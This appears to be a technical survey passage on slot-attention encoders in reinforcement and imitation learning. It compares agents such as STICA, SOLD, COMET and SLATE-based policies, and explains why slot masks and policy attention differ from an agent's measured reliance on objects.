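The correlation between ball and paddle in Pong matters more once it breaks. Wiedemer and colleagues trained slot attention on images of two shapes, using only a diagonal strip of the possible combinations of their properties. The model therefore saw every state of each shape but few of the possible pairings, and they then tested it on new ones. The table gives R² (1 is perfect) for predicting an object's true properties from its slot and for reconstructing the image.

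| Version of slot attention | Properties, familiar pairs | Properties, new pairs | Image, familiar pairs | Image, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| With an additive decoder | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Also with a consistency loss | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Also with fixed starting slots | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The additive version replaces the softmax with a separate mask for each slot. For the consistency loss, the model mixes slots from two images, decodes the mixture into a new image, and encodes that image. The loss penalises any difference between the resulting slots and the ones in the mixture. Adding this loss had the largest effect on the slots themselves, which suggests the encoder was the weaker part.

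Standard slot attention had trouble even though the images were very simple, with two shapes that never overlapped on a black background. This makes it harder to interpret the experiments in which researchers changed the Pong opponent's behaviour. A "lazy" opponent leads to combinations of ball and paddle positions that were rare in training. If a slot-based agent then played badly, the cause could be a policy that relied on the wrong object or an encoder that no longer described the objects correctly.

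### The cost of missing a small ball

The theorems describe models with no reconstruction error. Real training stops at some small error, and a small object can disappear inside it.

An 84 by 84 image has 7,056 pixels, so a ball of 8 pixels covers 0.11% of it. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the decoder leaves out a white ball on a black background, the squared error is 1 at each of the ball's 8 pixels and 0 elsewhere, for a mean of 8 / 7,056 ≈ 0.0011. The mean would be the same if every pixel were wrong by √(8 / 7,056) ≈ 0.034, or about 3% of the brightness range, which a person would hardly notice. At half the contrast, leaving out the ball produces only a quarter as much error.

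Encoding the ball's position also reduces squared error only a little unless the position is quite precise. Suppose the slots narrow it down to ten places that do not overlap, all equally likely. Leaving the ball out gives a total squared error of 8. Drawing it at full brightness in one of the ten places gives 14.4 on average, because a wrong guess misses 8 pixels and adds 8 false ones. The best choice is to paint all ten places at a tenth of full brightness, which gives 7.2, only 10% less than leaving the ball out.

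A slot can still represent an object as small as the ball in Pong. Pong's background never changes, and once the decoder redraws it almost perfectly, the ball accounts for much of the remaining error. A slot is less likely to represent a small ball in a game with a detailed, scrolling background, where training still has many other errors to reduce.

The reconstruction loss does not depend on rewards or actions. An irrelevant object with the same size and contrast as Pong's ball would contribute as much to the loss as the ball does, and the large score digits contribute more. Training may therefore produce a clean slot for the score and none for the ball.

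A low error does not guarantee separate objects either, so a designer who picks the run with the lowest loss could pick one with worse slots. The striped run on Tetrominoes had an unusually high error, but *Complex-Valued Autoencoders for Object Discovery* (2022) reports the reverse for slot attention trained on greyscale images of a handwritten digit and a simple shape. The model struggled to separate the two, and the runs that failed to do so reconstructed the images better. Separation improved greatly when the digits were both smaller and purely black and white, though some slots then held half a digit.

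### A separate vector for the background

One remedy for background in the slots is to give the decoder another source for it. Nishimoto and Matsubara (2026), in *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, do this in STICA, an agent that learns a world model made of slots and trains its policy inside it. STICA learns one extra vector that is the same for every image. The decoder draws a background picture from this vector and mixes it in with the rest:

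x̂ = Σₖ m̃ₖ ⊙ xₖ + m̃_BG ⊙ x_BG.

The background's mask score is fixed at 0 before the softmax. If all five slots have a score of −5 at some pixel, the background gets a weight of 0.97 there. If one slot's score rises to 5, that slot gets a weight of 0.99. The background can therefore account for a pixel with almost no contribution from the slots, which the standard decoder does not allow. This leaves the slots' limited capacity for things that change between images.

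Nishimoto and Matsubara tested STICA mainly on Safety Gym, a set of simulated 3D navigation tasks seen through the agent's own camera. STICA's background vector is meant to hold the fixed layout and the visible part of the agent's own body. When they removed it, one slot took over the background and the body but also held traces of other objects, and the background showed faintly in the object slots. Scores also fell modestly. The separation looked cleaner with the vector, but the evidence for this is example images.

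Even with the vector, leftover slots captured the horizon when fewer than five objects were in view. The encoder also has no background option of its own, so background features can enter a slot even if the decoder never uses that slot to draw them.

STICA limits how much information a slot can hold more tightly than most agents do. It converts each slot into 16 choices among 8 categories, or 48 bits, which is far less than 128 unrestricted numbers can hold. A position in a 64-by-64 image takes 12 bits, so a slot still has room for about four positions.

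The policy receives the slots but not the background vector, so anything that never changes can be missing from its input. In another of STICA's test tasks, the agent must push a blue square to a goal that is always in the bottom left corner. The background vector could absorb the goal marker, and the policy could still learn to push towards that corner, because its weights can store a fixed position. The slots might then show no goal, even though the agent's behaviour depended on where the goal was.

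### Other things to predict

Many models keep slot attention but change what the slots are used to predict. ObjectZero, the agent in *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov, 2026), uses two of these models, SLATE for synthetic or stylised images and DINOSAUR for realistic ones.

SLATE first converts the image into discrete tokens, each a code for a small patch chosen from a learned dictionary. A transformer then predicts the tokens one after another, using all the slots and the tokens so far. The loss is

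L = −Σₜ log p(tokenₜ | earlier tokens, slots).

The earlier tokens contain much of the information about local colour and texture, so the slots mainly have to supply what those tokens lack, such as which object comes next and where it begins. The decoder can combine slots freely, which the identifiability theorems rule out. It also produces no separate image for each slot. *Improving Object-centric Learning with Query Optimization* (2022) notes that mixture decoders and transformer decoders require different ways of showing what the slots have learned. Pictures of SLATE's slots usually show attention maps instead of the regions that a mixture decoder produces.

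Reconstructing tokens instead of pixels may help with small objects. If each token covered 4 by 4 pixels, an 84-by-84 image would have 441 tokens, and a ball 2 pixels wide and 4 high would affect one to four of them, or 0.2% to 0.9%. The penalty for a wrong token also does not depend directly on the ball's contrast. But this helps only if the token dictionary has a code for a patch containing a ball, and the dictionary is learned through pixel reconstruction.

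DINOSAUR keeps a squared error but reconstructs pre-trained features instead of pixels. The slots no longer need to record every shade of colour, but what they hold depends on how another network was trained. A vision network typically produces one feature vector per patch. If a patch covers 16 by 16 pixels, a ball made up of eight pixels fills 3% of it, and the slots can record the ball only if it changes that patch's features enough to noticeably affect the error. A network trained on photographs may not be sensitive to the ball.

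### Predicting slots instead of images

*GOLeWM* (Donninelli and Panizon, 2026) trains a model without reconstruction. The model encodes each frame into slots and learns to predict the next frame's slots from the current slots and the action. It learns from recorded trajectories without rewards, and it acts by searching for actions whose predicted outcome resembles a picture of the goal.

Under this objective, the model can predict the next slots with zero error if the encoder gives the same slots for every image. To prevent this collapse, a second branch merges the slots into one vector for the whole scene and predicts how that vector will change. An added penalty pushes the scene vectors to spread out in a Gaussian distribution, which they can't do if every image has the same slots. Without the penalty, success on a task of pushing a T-shaped block fell from 98.3% to 1.3%.

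On that task, the slots for the pusher and the block accounted for 95.9% of the variation in the slot vectors. The slot for the fixed background hardly changed from frame to frame and accounted for less than 0.01%. A moving object's influence on this loss also depends on how much the slots vary, and only indirectly on how many pixels it covers. This could favour a small, fast ball, but none of the four test tasks included an object as small as the ball in Pong.

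Donninelli and Panizon also trained a version that replaced the scene-level branch and its penalty with image reconstruction. It succeeded in 82.3% of trials on average, compared with 92.9% for the full model. All of the difference came from the two tasks that involved moving a block or a cube. So reconstructing the image is not necessary for useful slots, and may not be the best way to get them.

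The regions varied more between training runs than the scores did. Every run produced a slot for the pusher, but the region for the block ranged from a small patch to most of its area. An additional loss term encourages each slot to select similar content in every frame. Removing it made the regions overlap more but barely changed planning success, which fell from 98.3% to 97.0% in a single run of each version.

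Training the slots on prediction doesn't tie them to the task either. Tracking a distractor that moves predictably lowers the prediction loss, whether or not the distractor affects the reward.

### Training by reward alone

Locatello and colleagues suggested that slot attention could learn directly from a control or planning task, with no decoder. Vakhitov and colleagues compared ObjectZero with two agents of this kind, OC-SA and OC-CA, which trained their slots while learning the policy. Both did worse than ObjectZero, whose slots came from earlier training on images.

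Reward is the only one of these signals that directly favours the ball over an ornament, however few pixels the ball covers. But it does not require each slot to represent one object. If the opponent's paddle predicts the right move, the slots can leave out the ball, and if a mixture of ball and paddle works well, one slot can hold both. Locatello and colleagues did get slots for individual objects without reconstruction in their supervised experiments, but their labels listed the properties of every object, whereas a reward is a single number for the whole screen and in Pong is usually zero.

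Slots trained by reconstruction tend to hold regions that people recognise, whether or not those regions matter to the task. Training with reward instead produces slots that matter to the task, but someone inspecting the agent can be less sure of recognising what they hold.

### When the training images come from random play

Designers often train the slot encoder on images collected by an agent that acts at random, and then freeze it while the policy learns. ObjectZero does this with both SLATE and DINOSAUR. The encoder's training images then cover only the situations that random actions produce. A random Pong player seldom returns the ball, for example, so its images would include few long rallies.

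*SOLD* (Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues, 2024) shows what can go wrong. Its agent controls a simulated robot arm and learns its policy inside a slot-based world model. The encoder is SAVi, the video version of slot attention, pretrained on about a million frames of random behaviour. Some tasks require the robot to pick up a block, but random movements almost never lift one off the table, so hardly any of those frames showed a block in the air.

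With a frozen encoder, a green target block dissolved in the reconstruction as the robot lifted it. In another example, the frozen model merged a lifted blue block with blue parts of the robot's arm, then drew the arm in the gap between the gripper's fingers. The block had effectively vanished from the slots just when the task depended on it. Someone looking at the slot pictures might conclude that the agent was ignoring the block, when the encoder had failed to pass it on.

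SOLD avoids this by continuing to train the encoder on the agent's own experience, at a lower learning rate. In both examples the updated encoder redrew the lifted block correctly. The comparison shows that the failure can happen and further training can repair it. Mosbach and colleagues give no measurements for it, so how often either occurs is unknown.

Even the updated slots do not exactly match the objects a person would list. In some scenes the robot occupied three slots, with the gripper's jaws held separately, and in others an object and its shadow shared one slot. Both are reasonable ways to divide an image for redrawing. A shadow's position, for example, follows from the object's.

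The reward never adjusts SOLD's encoder directly, but it affects the encoder indirectly by changing the training data. As the policy improves, the robot lifts more blocks, so more images of lifted blocks enter the data and the encoder learns to represent them. The contents of the slots can therefore shift during training, and a label given to a slot early on may no longer fit at the end.

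## How a policy uses slots, and what this does to performance

In a strict slot-based agent, the slots are the policy network's only view of the screen. If E turns an image x into slots and f is the policy network, the probability of action a is

π(a | x) = f(a, E(x)).

If two images produce the same slots, the agent chooses each action with the same probability in both. For example, if the encoder misses the ball in Pong, so that moving the ball changes none of the slots, the ball's position in that frame cannot affect the paddle, however good the policy is. This follows from the design alone, which does not guarantee that a ball with a clear slot of its own will affect the action.

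Many policies also read slots from earlier frames, and the rule then applies to the whole history. An object that is now hidden can still affect the action if the slots from an earlier frame recorded it.

Some agents also give the policy image features that don't pass through the object vectors. OC-STORM, a 2025 agent that *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* describes among earlier work, combines object vectors with features of the whole image. Such an agent could follow the ball through the whole-image features even if no object vector contained it, and a picture of its objects would then omit what mattered most. Robots often have inputs that don't come from the image, such as the angles of their joints.

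### Reading a set that has no order

Slots have no fixed order, so a policy can receive the same five slots in any of 120 orders. All of these orders represent the same scene, so a good policy should act the same way for each.

The simplest way for a policy to use slots is to concatenate them and feed them to an MLP. Five slots of 128 numbers make 640 inputs, each with its own weights, so what the MLP learns about a ball in the second slot does not carry over to a ball in the fifth. It has to learn a rule about one object five times, once for each slot. It has to learn a rule about two different objects, such as "line the paddle up with the ball", 20 times, once for each way to place them in the slots.

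Other readers give the same answer for any order by design. Deep Sets applies one small network to every slot and adds up the results. A relation network does the same for every pair of slots. A transformer adds an extra learned vector, the output token, to the set. With a query q from the output token, and a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ from each slot j, ordinary attention gives

h = Σⱼ aⱼ vⱼ, with aⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(q · kₘ / √d),

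where d is the number of entries in a key. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so neither does h. (The token usually attends to itself too, which the formula leaves out.) A last small network turns h into action probabilities or a value estimate. The weights aⱼ are the policy attention, which designers often draw on the screen.

In a transformer with several layers, the slots also attend to one another before the output token reads them. To find the odd one out among four shapes, for example, earlier layers could compare the slots with one another, and the output token could then pick the one without a match.

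### Where pretrained slots helped in 2023

Yoon and colleagues tested how much this choice of reader matters, as part of the first systematic study of pretrained slots in reinforcement learning. They trained the policies with PPO, a widely used actor-critic method that limits how far each update can change the policy. Each agent had 2 million steps, and the results are averages over three random seeds. Four of the five tasks use flat coloured shapes on a plain background, where the agent is a red circle that moves up, down, left or right:

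- In Object Goal, it must touch the blue square before it touches anything else.
- In Object Interaction, it must push the blue square into a corner.
- In Object Comparison, it must touch the one object that has no duplicate.
- In Property Comparison, it must touch the one object whose colour or shape is unique.

The fifth task, Object Reaching, is a 3D version of Object Goal in which a simulated robot finger must touch a blue cube. In all five tasks, the agent receives a reward only when it succeeds.

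The table gives success rates on the four flat tasks. A transformer reads the grid features and the slots.

| Input to the policy | Object Goal | Object Interaction | Object Comparison | Property Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True properties of each object | 0.974 | 0.795 | 0.973 | 0.968 |
| One vector from a convolutional network | 0.987 | 0.784 | 0.225 | 0.232 |
| Grid of convolutional features | 0.976 | 0.291 | 0.192 | 0.189 |
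| Slots from original slot attention | 0.983 | 0.000 | 0.975 | 0.947 |
| Slots from SLATE | 0.985 | 0.787 | 0.979 | 0.980 |

The slots greatly improved performance on the two comparison tasks but made little difference elsewhere. On the comparison tasks, the convolutional agents succeeded about a quarter of the time, roughly what an agent would achieve by touching one of the four objects at random. The grid features also failed, even with a transformer to compare them, so the transformer alone was not enough. On Object Goal, an ordinary convolutional network did as well as the slots. On Object Interaction, it matched SLATE, while the original slot attention never succeeded.

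Slots did have an advantage on Object Goal in more crowded scenes. With six objects instead of four, the convolutional agent's success rate fell from 0.985 to 0.746, while SLATE's fell only from 0.979 to 0.95.

Success depended on the reader as much as on the slots. When Yoon and colleagues replaced the transformer with an MLP, SLATE's success on Object Comparison fell from 0.979 to 0.238, again about chance. On Object Goal it fell only to 0.9, perhaps because that task does not require comparing objects. The next table shows results for two of the tasks with all four readers.

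| Reader | SLATE slots, Object Interaction | SLATE slots, Property Comparison | True properties, Object Interaction | True properties, Property Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.787 | 0.980 | 0.027 | 0.968 |
| Deep Sets | 0.103 | 0.513 | 0.697 | 0.880 |
| Relation network | 0.093 | 0.150 | 0.317 | 0.870 |
| MLP | 0.030 | 0.229 | 0.795 | – |

On Object Interaction, perfect information about the objects was nearly useless with a transformer but worked well with an MLP. So a slot-based agent can fail without its slots being bad. Yoon and colleagues suggest that SLATE's slots suit a transformer reader because a transformer decoder shaped them during pretraining. Consistent with this, a version of the original slot attention as large as SLATE scored higher on Object Interaction with Deep Sets (0.273) than with a transformer (0.047), though both scores are poor.

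The usual measures of slot quality did not predict the agents' success. On images from Object Interaction, the original slot attention separated the objects slightly better than SLATE, with an ARI of 0.936 against 0.919, and had half the reconstruction error, but the agent using it failed completely at the task. Across all four flat tasks, ARI correlated negatively with success. This is little evidence that worse segmentation helps, because the comparison included only four slot models and all of them separated the objects well. Still, a designer can't pick the best encoder for an agent from its segmentation score.

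SLATE also performed best on the robot task, outperforming the convolutional agent and even an agent that received the true state of the robot and the objects. Yet its slots sometimes split an object between them and did not capture the robot finger accurately. An agent can therefore perform well with slots that a person would call wrong, which makes images of the slots less useful for interpreting the agent.

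Yoon and colleagues also tested the trained agents on scenes unlike those in training. With six objects instead of four, the SLATE agent still succeeded 92% of the time on Object Comparison. When both colours were new, its success rate fell from 95.0% to 64.7%. The success rate of the agent given the true object properties fell much further, from 93.3% to 18.3%. However, that agent received colours as index numbers, and a new index contains no information about what the colour looks like, so the comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of slots.

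The researchers made Property Comparison, one of the tasks SLATE was best at, harder by letting objects also differ in size. Every agent then failed to solve it within 2 million steps, including SLATE and the agent given the objects' true properties.

### SOLD reads the whole history

SOLD, the robot-arm agent whose encoder keeps learning alongside the policy, reads its slots with a Slot Aggregation Transformer. According to Mosbach and colleagues, this transformer takes the slots from every time step so far and adds one output token per step, plus four "register" tokens that give the network room for intermediate results. Tokens can attend only to the current and earlier time steps. The output and register tokens of one step also cannot attend to those of earlier steps, so all information about the past has to come from the earlier slots.

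Because slots have no order but time does, the reader needs some way to tell old slots from new ones. It uses a method called ALiBi, which lowers the attention score of a token in proportion to its age. For a token at time t that looks back at a slot from time s, the score becomes

q · k / √d − m (t − s),

where m is a fixed positive number that differs between the attention heads, the parallel copies of the attention step. If m were 0.1, a slot from 15 steps ago would need a dot-product term 1.5 higher than a current slot's to get the same weight. Recent slots therefore have an advantage, but a strong enough match can overcome it, which matters when a robot arm hides the goal for a while.

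A small network then turns the output token into the mean and spread of a bell-shaped distribution over arm movements. The critic and the reward predictor have the same design. The actor and critic learn entirely from sequences of up to 15 steps that the world model generates.

Mosbach and colleagues compared SOLD with DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, two strong agents that each encode the whole scene in one representation. DreamerV3 is a recent version of Dreamer, and TD-MPC2 plans with a world model that learns to predict rewards and values instead of images. In four of the eight tasks, the agent can recognise the target by its red colour. In the other four, the target is the odd one out among three to five objects, so its colour changes from episode to episode. The table shows average success rates in per cent, with three seeds per task.

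| Agent | Red-target tasks | Odd-one-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SOLD | 89.4 | 74.6 |
| SOLD with one vector instead of slots | 55.1 | 6.9 |
| DreamerV3 | 81.7 | 33.1 |
| TD-MPC2 | 84.2 | 17.3 |

As in 2023, slots help most when the agent has to compare objects, this time against much stronger competitors. The version of SOLD without slots had about 60 million parameters, compared with SOLD's 12 million, so a lack of capacity can't explain its poor results.

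SOLD's lead on the red-target tasks is less solid than the average suggests. DreamerV3 beat it by 14 points at pushing a red block and by 11 at picking one up. SOLD's higher average comes mainly from a task where the agent must reach the reddest of several objects, which also requires comparing them. SOLD succeeded at that task 91% of the time, against 79% for TD-MPC2 and 46% for DreamerV3. Results for picking up the odd block also varied widely. SOLD averaged 56.4% with a standard deviation of 25 points, and DreamerV3 averaged 33.9% with a standard deviation of 36 points.

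Mosbach and colleagues also tested SOLD on tasks outside their own set. It succeeded every time at pressing a button and hammering a nail. On two classic control problems, it scored 497 for balancing a pole on a cart and 645 for spinning an object with a finger. Standard episodes of those problems allow up to 1,000 points, so SOLD could handle scenes that do not divide naturally into objects, but not especially well.

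### Attention scaled by relevance scores

Policy attention can spread over every slot, including slots that hold nothing useful. STICA, the agent with a separate background vector, has a reader designed to restrict this attention. The reader gives each slot k a relevance score pₖ between 0 and 1, which Nishimoto and Matsubara call a causality score. They first distinguish three kinds of token: the target (the output token for the action or the value), relevant objects and irrelevant objects. The matrix G specifies which kinds may influence which, with receivers as rows and senders as columns.

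| G | From target | From relevant object | From irrelevant object |
|---|---|---|---|
| To target | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| To relevant object | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| To irrelevant object | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Nobody tells the agent which objects are relevant, so a small network estimates pₖ from the contents of the slot. A second matrix, W, has one row per token. The target's row is (1, 0, 0), and the row of slot k is (0, pₖ, 1 − pₖ), which treats the slot as partly relevant and partly irrelevant. The modulated attention is

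CA = Norm( softmax(QKᵀ / √d) ⊙ WGWᵀ ) V,

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and Norm rescales each row to sum to 1. Multiplying out WGWᵀ gives the factor for each pair of tokens:

- from slot j to the target: pⱼ
- from slot j to slot i: pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ)
- from the target to any slot: 0
- from the target to itself: 1.

For example, suppose ordinary attention gives the target token weights of 0.2 for itself, 0.2 for the ball, 0.2 for the opponent's paddle and 0.4 for the score display, and the relevance scores for the last three are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Multiplying those three weights by their scores and leaving the target's own weight unchanged gives 0.2, 0.18, 0.10 and 0.04. After rescaling to sum to 1, the weights are about 0.38, 0.35, 0.19 and 0.08, so the score display drops from the largest weight to the smallest.

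Some information about an object with a low score can still reach the target. If the ball has a score of 0.9 and the score display 0.1, the factor between their slots is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. Some information about the display can move into the ball's slot in one layer, then pass from there to the target in the next layer with a factor of 0.9. STICA's policy has ten such layers. This indirect route is blocked only when the scores are exactly 0 and 1.

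COMET, the agent in *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, uses the same formula, but its slots first pass through a transformer. The transformer can add information to each slot from all the others, from slots at earlier steps and from some of the agent's recent actions, so the slot for the ball may also contain information about the paddle when the policy scores it. The loss has terms for predicting slots, rewards, actions and values, but none that compares the relevance scores with a target. The paper keeps the name "causality scores" but says to treat them as learned relevance weights, not as measured causal effects. Nishimoto and Matsubara likewise say they do not mean causality in the sense of causal inference.

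### Results for STICA and COMET

Nishimoto and Matsubara tested STICA on eight navigation tasks from Safety Gym. Four involve driving to a goal, and four involve pressing the correct one of several buttons. STICA's average return was 12.4. DreamerV3 got 10.2, TD-MPC2 got 3.7, and TWM, the single-representation agent on which STICA is based, got 8.4.

STICA's advantage was greatest on three of the four button tasks. On the button task with the simpler of the two vehicles and fewer objects, for example, STICA scored 11.5 and the next best agent scored 4.9. On the easiest goal task, DreamerV3 outscored STICA, 19.1 to 13.6. Nishimoto and Matsubara suggest that one representation of the whole scene is enough when there are few objects.

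STICA was tested on two button tasks with its parts removed one after another. Using slots only in the world model hardly improved on TWM. Replacing the original policy and value networks with transformers that read the slots gave a noticeable gain. Adding the background vector gave a modest gain, and adding relevance-weighted attention gave a large one. Most of the benefit therefore came from how the policy read the slots, much as in the 2023 experiments, but two tasks are a narrow basis for a general claim.

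STICA also did better than its competitors on three of the tasks from Yoon and colleagues. Its success rate was 0.737 on Object Goal, 0.333 on Object Interaction and 0.867 on Object Reaching, compared with 0.677, 0.156 and 0.697 for DreamerV3. These agents had only 100,000 steps, a twentieth of what the 2023 agents had, so their lower scores are not evidence that agents have become worse since then.

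Nishimoto and Matsubara left out the two comparison tasks because the tasks did not fit the idea behind relevance-weighted attention. In an odd-one-out task, no object is irrelevant until the agent has compared it with the others. COMET, using the same attention formula, learned both tasks faster than its competitors and reached higher final performance.

COMET chooses each move by Monte Carlo tree search, which runs 50 simulations of action sequences in the world model and favours the branches that turn out well. To predict the next slots, it attaches the action to every slot separately, because passing all the objects through a single action vector worked poorly. Its encoder is SLATE, DINOSAUR or Slot Contrast, depending on the task, and stays frozen while the policy learns.

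*Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* compares COMET with other slot-based agents, including SOLD where the actions allow it, and with UniZero, a similar planner without slots. Averaged over eight tasks, with each task's scores divided by the best result any agent achieved, COMET was ahead in the early stages of training. The results on individual tasks were mixed:

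- It was clearly best on the two comparison tasks and also did well on Object Goal.
- It was about level with the others on Object Interaction and on a shooting game, Defend the Line. Nearly every object in the shooting game matters, so there is little for the relevance scores to filter out.
- It did only moderately well at pushing a cube and lifting a block with a robot arm. The encoder sometimes put the cube and the background in one slot, and another slot-based agent, OCDreamer, coped better with such errors.

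Object Interaction is the most awkward case for relevance scores. The agent has to push the blue square, so it affects the reward only through a chain of contacts. The paper suggests that the matrix G is too simple to capture this. G separates relevant objects from irrelevant ones but does not represent the order in which they affect each other.

### Objects are not enough without a useful frame of reference

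An agent can also fail because its object vectors describe the right objects in a form that is hard for the policy to use. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) studies this without slot attention. Its agents receive a list of objects from the game's memory, with perfect types, positions and velocities. This rules out encoder errors and isolates how the policy reads the objects.

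Most such agents receive positions in screen coordinates. If a cauldron worth collecting is five pixels to the right of the player, the numbers differ at every place on the screen, and the agent has to learn the same response again and again. Derstroff and colleagues instead measure everything from an anchor object, usually the player:

Δpᵢ = pᵢ − p_anchor.

They do the same for velocities. The distances between other objects are not lost, because Δpᵢ − Δpⱼ = pᵢ − pⱼ.

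The researchers trained agents on 13 Atari games with five seeds each. The scores below are scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is human play. Each is the mean of the middle half of the results, which reduces the effect of outliers.

| Agent | Screen coordinates | Relative to the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer over objects | 0.54 | 1.10 |
| MLP over objects | 0.62 | 0.77 |

A convolutional agent that saw only pixels scored 0.69, better than both agents that were given a perfect list of objects with screen coordinates. With relative coordinates, both of those agents did better. The transformer gained much more than the MLP, but Derstroff and colleagues attribute most of that difference to a few games, such as Asterix.

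Shuffling the order of the objects in the trained agents' input reduced the MLP agents' performance by 85% to 93% and had essentially no effect on the transformers. Shifting the whole scene on the screen halved the performance of the transformer with screen coordinates and had almost no effect on the one with relative coordinates.

Performance depended heavily on the choice of anchor. In Tag, a simple game of catching a target among moving distractors, the transformer made 22.4 catches per episode with the player as the anchor and 20.7 with the target. It made 0.7 with a distractor and 1.4 with a fixed landmark, about the same as with ordinary coordinates (1.8).

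Slots do not offer an easy way to express positions relative to the player. A slot may encode an object's position, but in learned numbers mixed with colour and shape, and nothing marks one of the slots as the player. A slot-based policy therefore has to compute relative positions itself. Relative coordinates would not remove the Pong shortcut either. If positions were measured from the agent's own paddle, the agent would directly receive the relative height of the opponent's paddle, which is the quantity the shortcut uses.

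### A claim that slots block shortcuts

The strongest recent claim that slots prevent shortcuts comes from a study of imitation learning, where a policy copies demonstrations and receives no reward. The policy uses slots in much the same way as a reinforcement learning policy does. Li, Chapin and colleagues (2026), in *More Structure, Not More Capacity*, trained a simulated robot arm on 1,000 demonstrations of picking up a red cube and moving it to a target. They tested it with cube and target positions absent from training.

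The encoder, SPOT, was trained on photographs and then frozen. It turned each of two camera images into seven slots. For comparison, the same policy received features directly from DINO, the vision network inside SPOT.

| Input to the policy | Vectors for both cameras | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slots from SPOT | 14 | 55.0% |
| One feature vector per image | 2 | 32.6% |
| Coarse grid of features | 32 | 31.7% |

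A full grid of 392 vectors reached only 1%, but it used so much memory that the policy was limited to one input frame and one planned step at a time, so Li and colleagues rightly draw no conclusion from it. The coarse grid is a more useful comparison because it had more vectors than the slots but did no better than a single vector per image. This suggests that the slots' advantage did not come from the number of vectors.

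Li and colleagues attribute the result to competition between slots. In their interpretation, each image patch goes mainly to one slot, so no slot can summarise the whole scene, and the policy cannot rely on scene-level cues, such as a background that happened to go with a certain target position in the demonstrations. They did not measure which cues any of the policies used.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Together, the seven slots cover the whole image, and in one example a single slot covers 122 of the 196 patches, mostly the table. The policy's transformer receives this slot along with the others and can combine them into any scene-level summary. A more mundane possibility is that the coarse grid, which had 16 vectors per camera in place of 196 patches, lost detail about a small cube that a slot could gather from every patch the cube touched.

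Even if competition between slots blocks scene-level shortcuts, it can't block a shortcut that relies on an object. For example, an agent that lines up its paddle with the opponent's is using a real object as a shortcut.

The arm's policy also received the robot's joint angles and the target's position, given as image coordinates from the simulator. Without the target's position, the slot-based policy succeeded only 31% of the time. On a harder task, stacking one cube on another, success fell to 5.3%, and in 72% of attempts the arm never grasped the cube. Li and colleagues attribute this to the arm hiding the cube from one of the cameras as it approaches, since the encoder processes each image separately and keeps no information about hidden objects. SOLD addresses this problem with a video encoder and a component that reads past slots, but nobody has compared the two systems on the same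 task.

### What slots cost

Slot-based agents take more computing time per step than convolutional ones. In the experiments by Yoon and colleagues, SLATE still reached a good policy sooner on the comparison tasks, where the convolutional agents learned almost nothing. On Object Goal, both kinds of agent took about the same time. On Object Interaction, SLATE needed more steps to reach the same level as the convolutional agents, and its slower steps considerably widened the gap in computing time.

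The newer agents also need a lot of compute. STICA trains for about five days on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, for 100,000 steps. COMET needs about 18 hours on a faster H100 for 500,000 steps, not counting the encoder's training. Derstroff and colleagues trained agents for 10 million steps in a little over four hours on an older V100, because they read the objects from the game's memory instead of finding them in the image.

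Pretraining adds to the computation required. SLATE learned from a million images in the 2023 study, about as many as SOLD's encoder. Computation also increases with the number of objects, because a transformer compares every token with every other. With ten slots, SOLD's reader processes 15 tokens per time step, so 20 steps make 300 tokens and up to 90,000 comparisons in each attention head of each layer. Doubling the number of slots would nearly triple the number of comparisons.

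## Slot masks, policy attention and reliance are three different things

In a slot-based Pong agent, slot masks show which parts of the screen went into each slot, and policy attention shows how much weight the policy network put on each slot. Plots of either can seem to show what the agent attends to, but neither measures reliance on the ball, meaning how the agent's action would change if the ball were somewhere else.

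### Definitions

The term "slot mask" can mean either a slot's encoder attention map, attn(i, j), usually from the last round, or its decoder mask, m̃ⱼ.

Policy attention consists of the weights aⱼ that the policy network places on the slots. In STICA and COMET, relevance scores scale these weights.

Reliance is how much the agent's action changes when the content of a slot, or the object itself, changes. Let S be the slots for a frame, and let S′ be the same slots with new content in slot j. One way to measure reliance on slot j is

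Rⱼ = ½ Σₐ |π(a | S) − π(a | S′)|,

where a runs over the possible actions. Suppose the agent moves up with probability 0.7 and down with probability 0.3, and new content in the ball's slot changes these to 0.2 and 0.8. Then Rⱼ is 0.5. If the probabilities stay the same, it is 0.

A researcher can measure the agent's reliance on the ball itself by editing the ball in the image and running the encoder again. The result can differ from the agent's reliance on the ball's slot, because the edit may change several slots and the ball's slot may also contain information about other things. A map of what matters to the agent is faithful to the extent that it matches measured reliance.

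| Quantity | Where it comes from | Can it change with the policy if the encoder is frozen? |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder attention map | Slot attention | No |
| Decoder mask | Decoder | No |
| Policy attention | Policy network | Yes |
| Relevance score | Small network inside the policy | Yes |
| Reliance | An experiment on the whole agent | Yes |

### Two maps for the same slot

Encoder maps and decoder masks often look alike because one reconstruction loss usually trains both networks, but they do not match exactly. *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* (2025) reports that attention weights often cover only small regions inside objects, while decoder masks come close to the full outline. A slot for a Pong paddle could therefore have an encoder map that covers only part of the paddle and a decoder mask that covers all of it.

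Moon and Heo (2026), in *Selective Synergistic Learning for Video Object-Centric Learning*, measured how closely a model's encoder maps match its decoder masks, using the adjusted Rand index (ARI), where 100 is a perfect match. Slot Contrast scored 73.0. The encoder maps had sharp edges but contained stray patches, while the decoder masks were smooth but blurred at the edges. Moon and Heo then trained the decoder to copy the encoder at the edges of regions, and the encoder to copy the decoder inside them, which raised the ARI to 85.7.

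*From Vicious to Virtuous Cycles* (2026) attributes the mismatch to the squared error. When the slots are noisy, the decoder can keep its error low by averaging over the possibilities, for example by drawing a faint ball in each of ten possible places. This blurry output is also the encoder's training signal, so the encoder gets little guidance on where the edges are.
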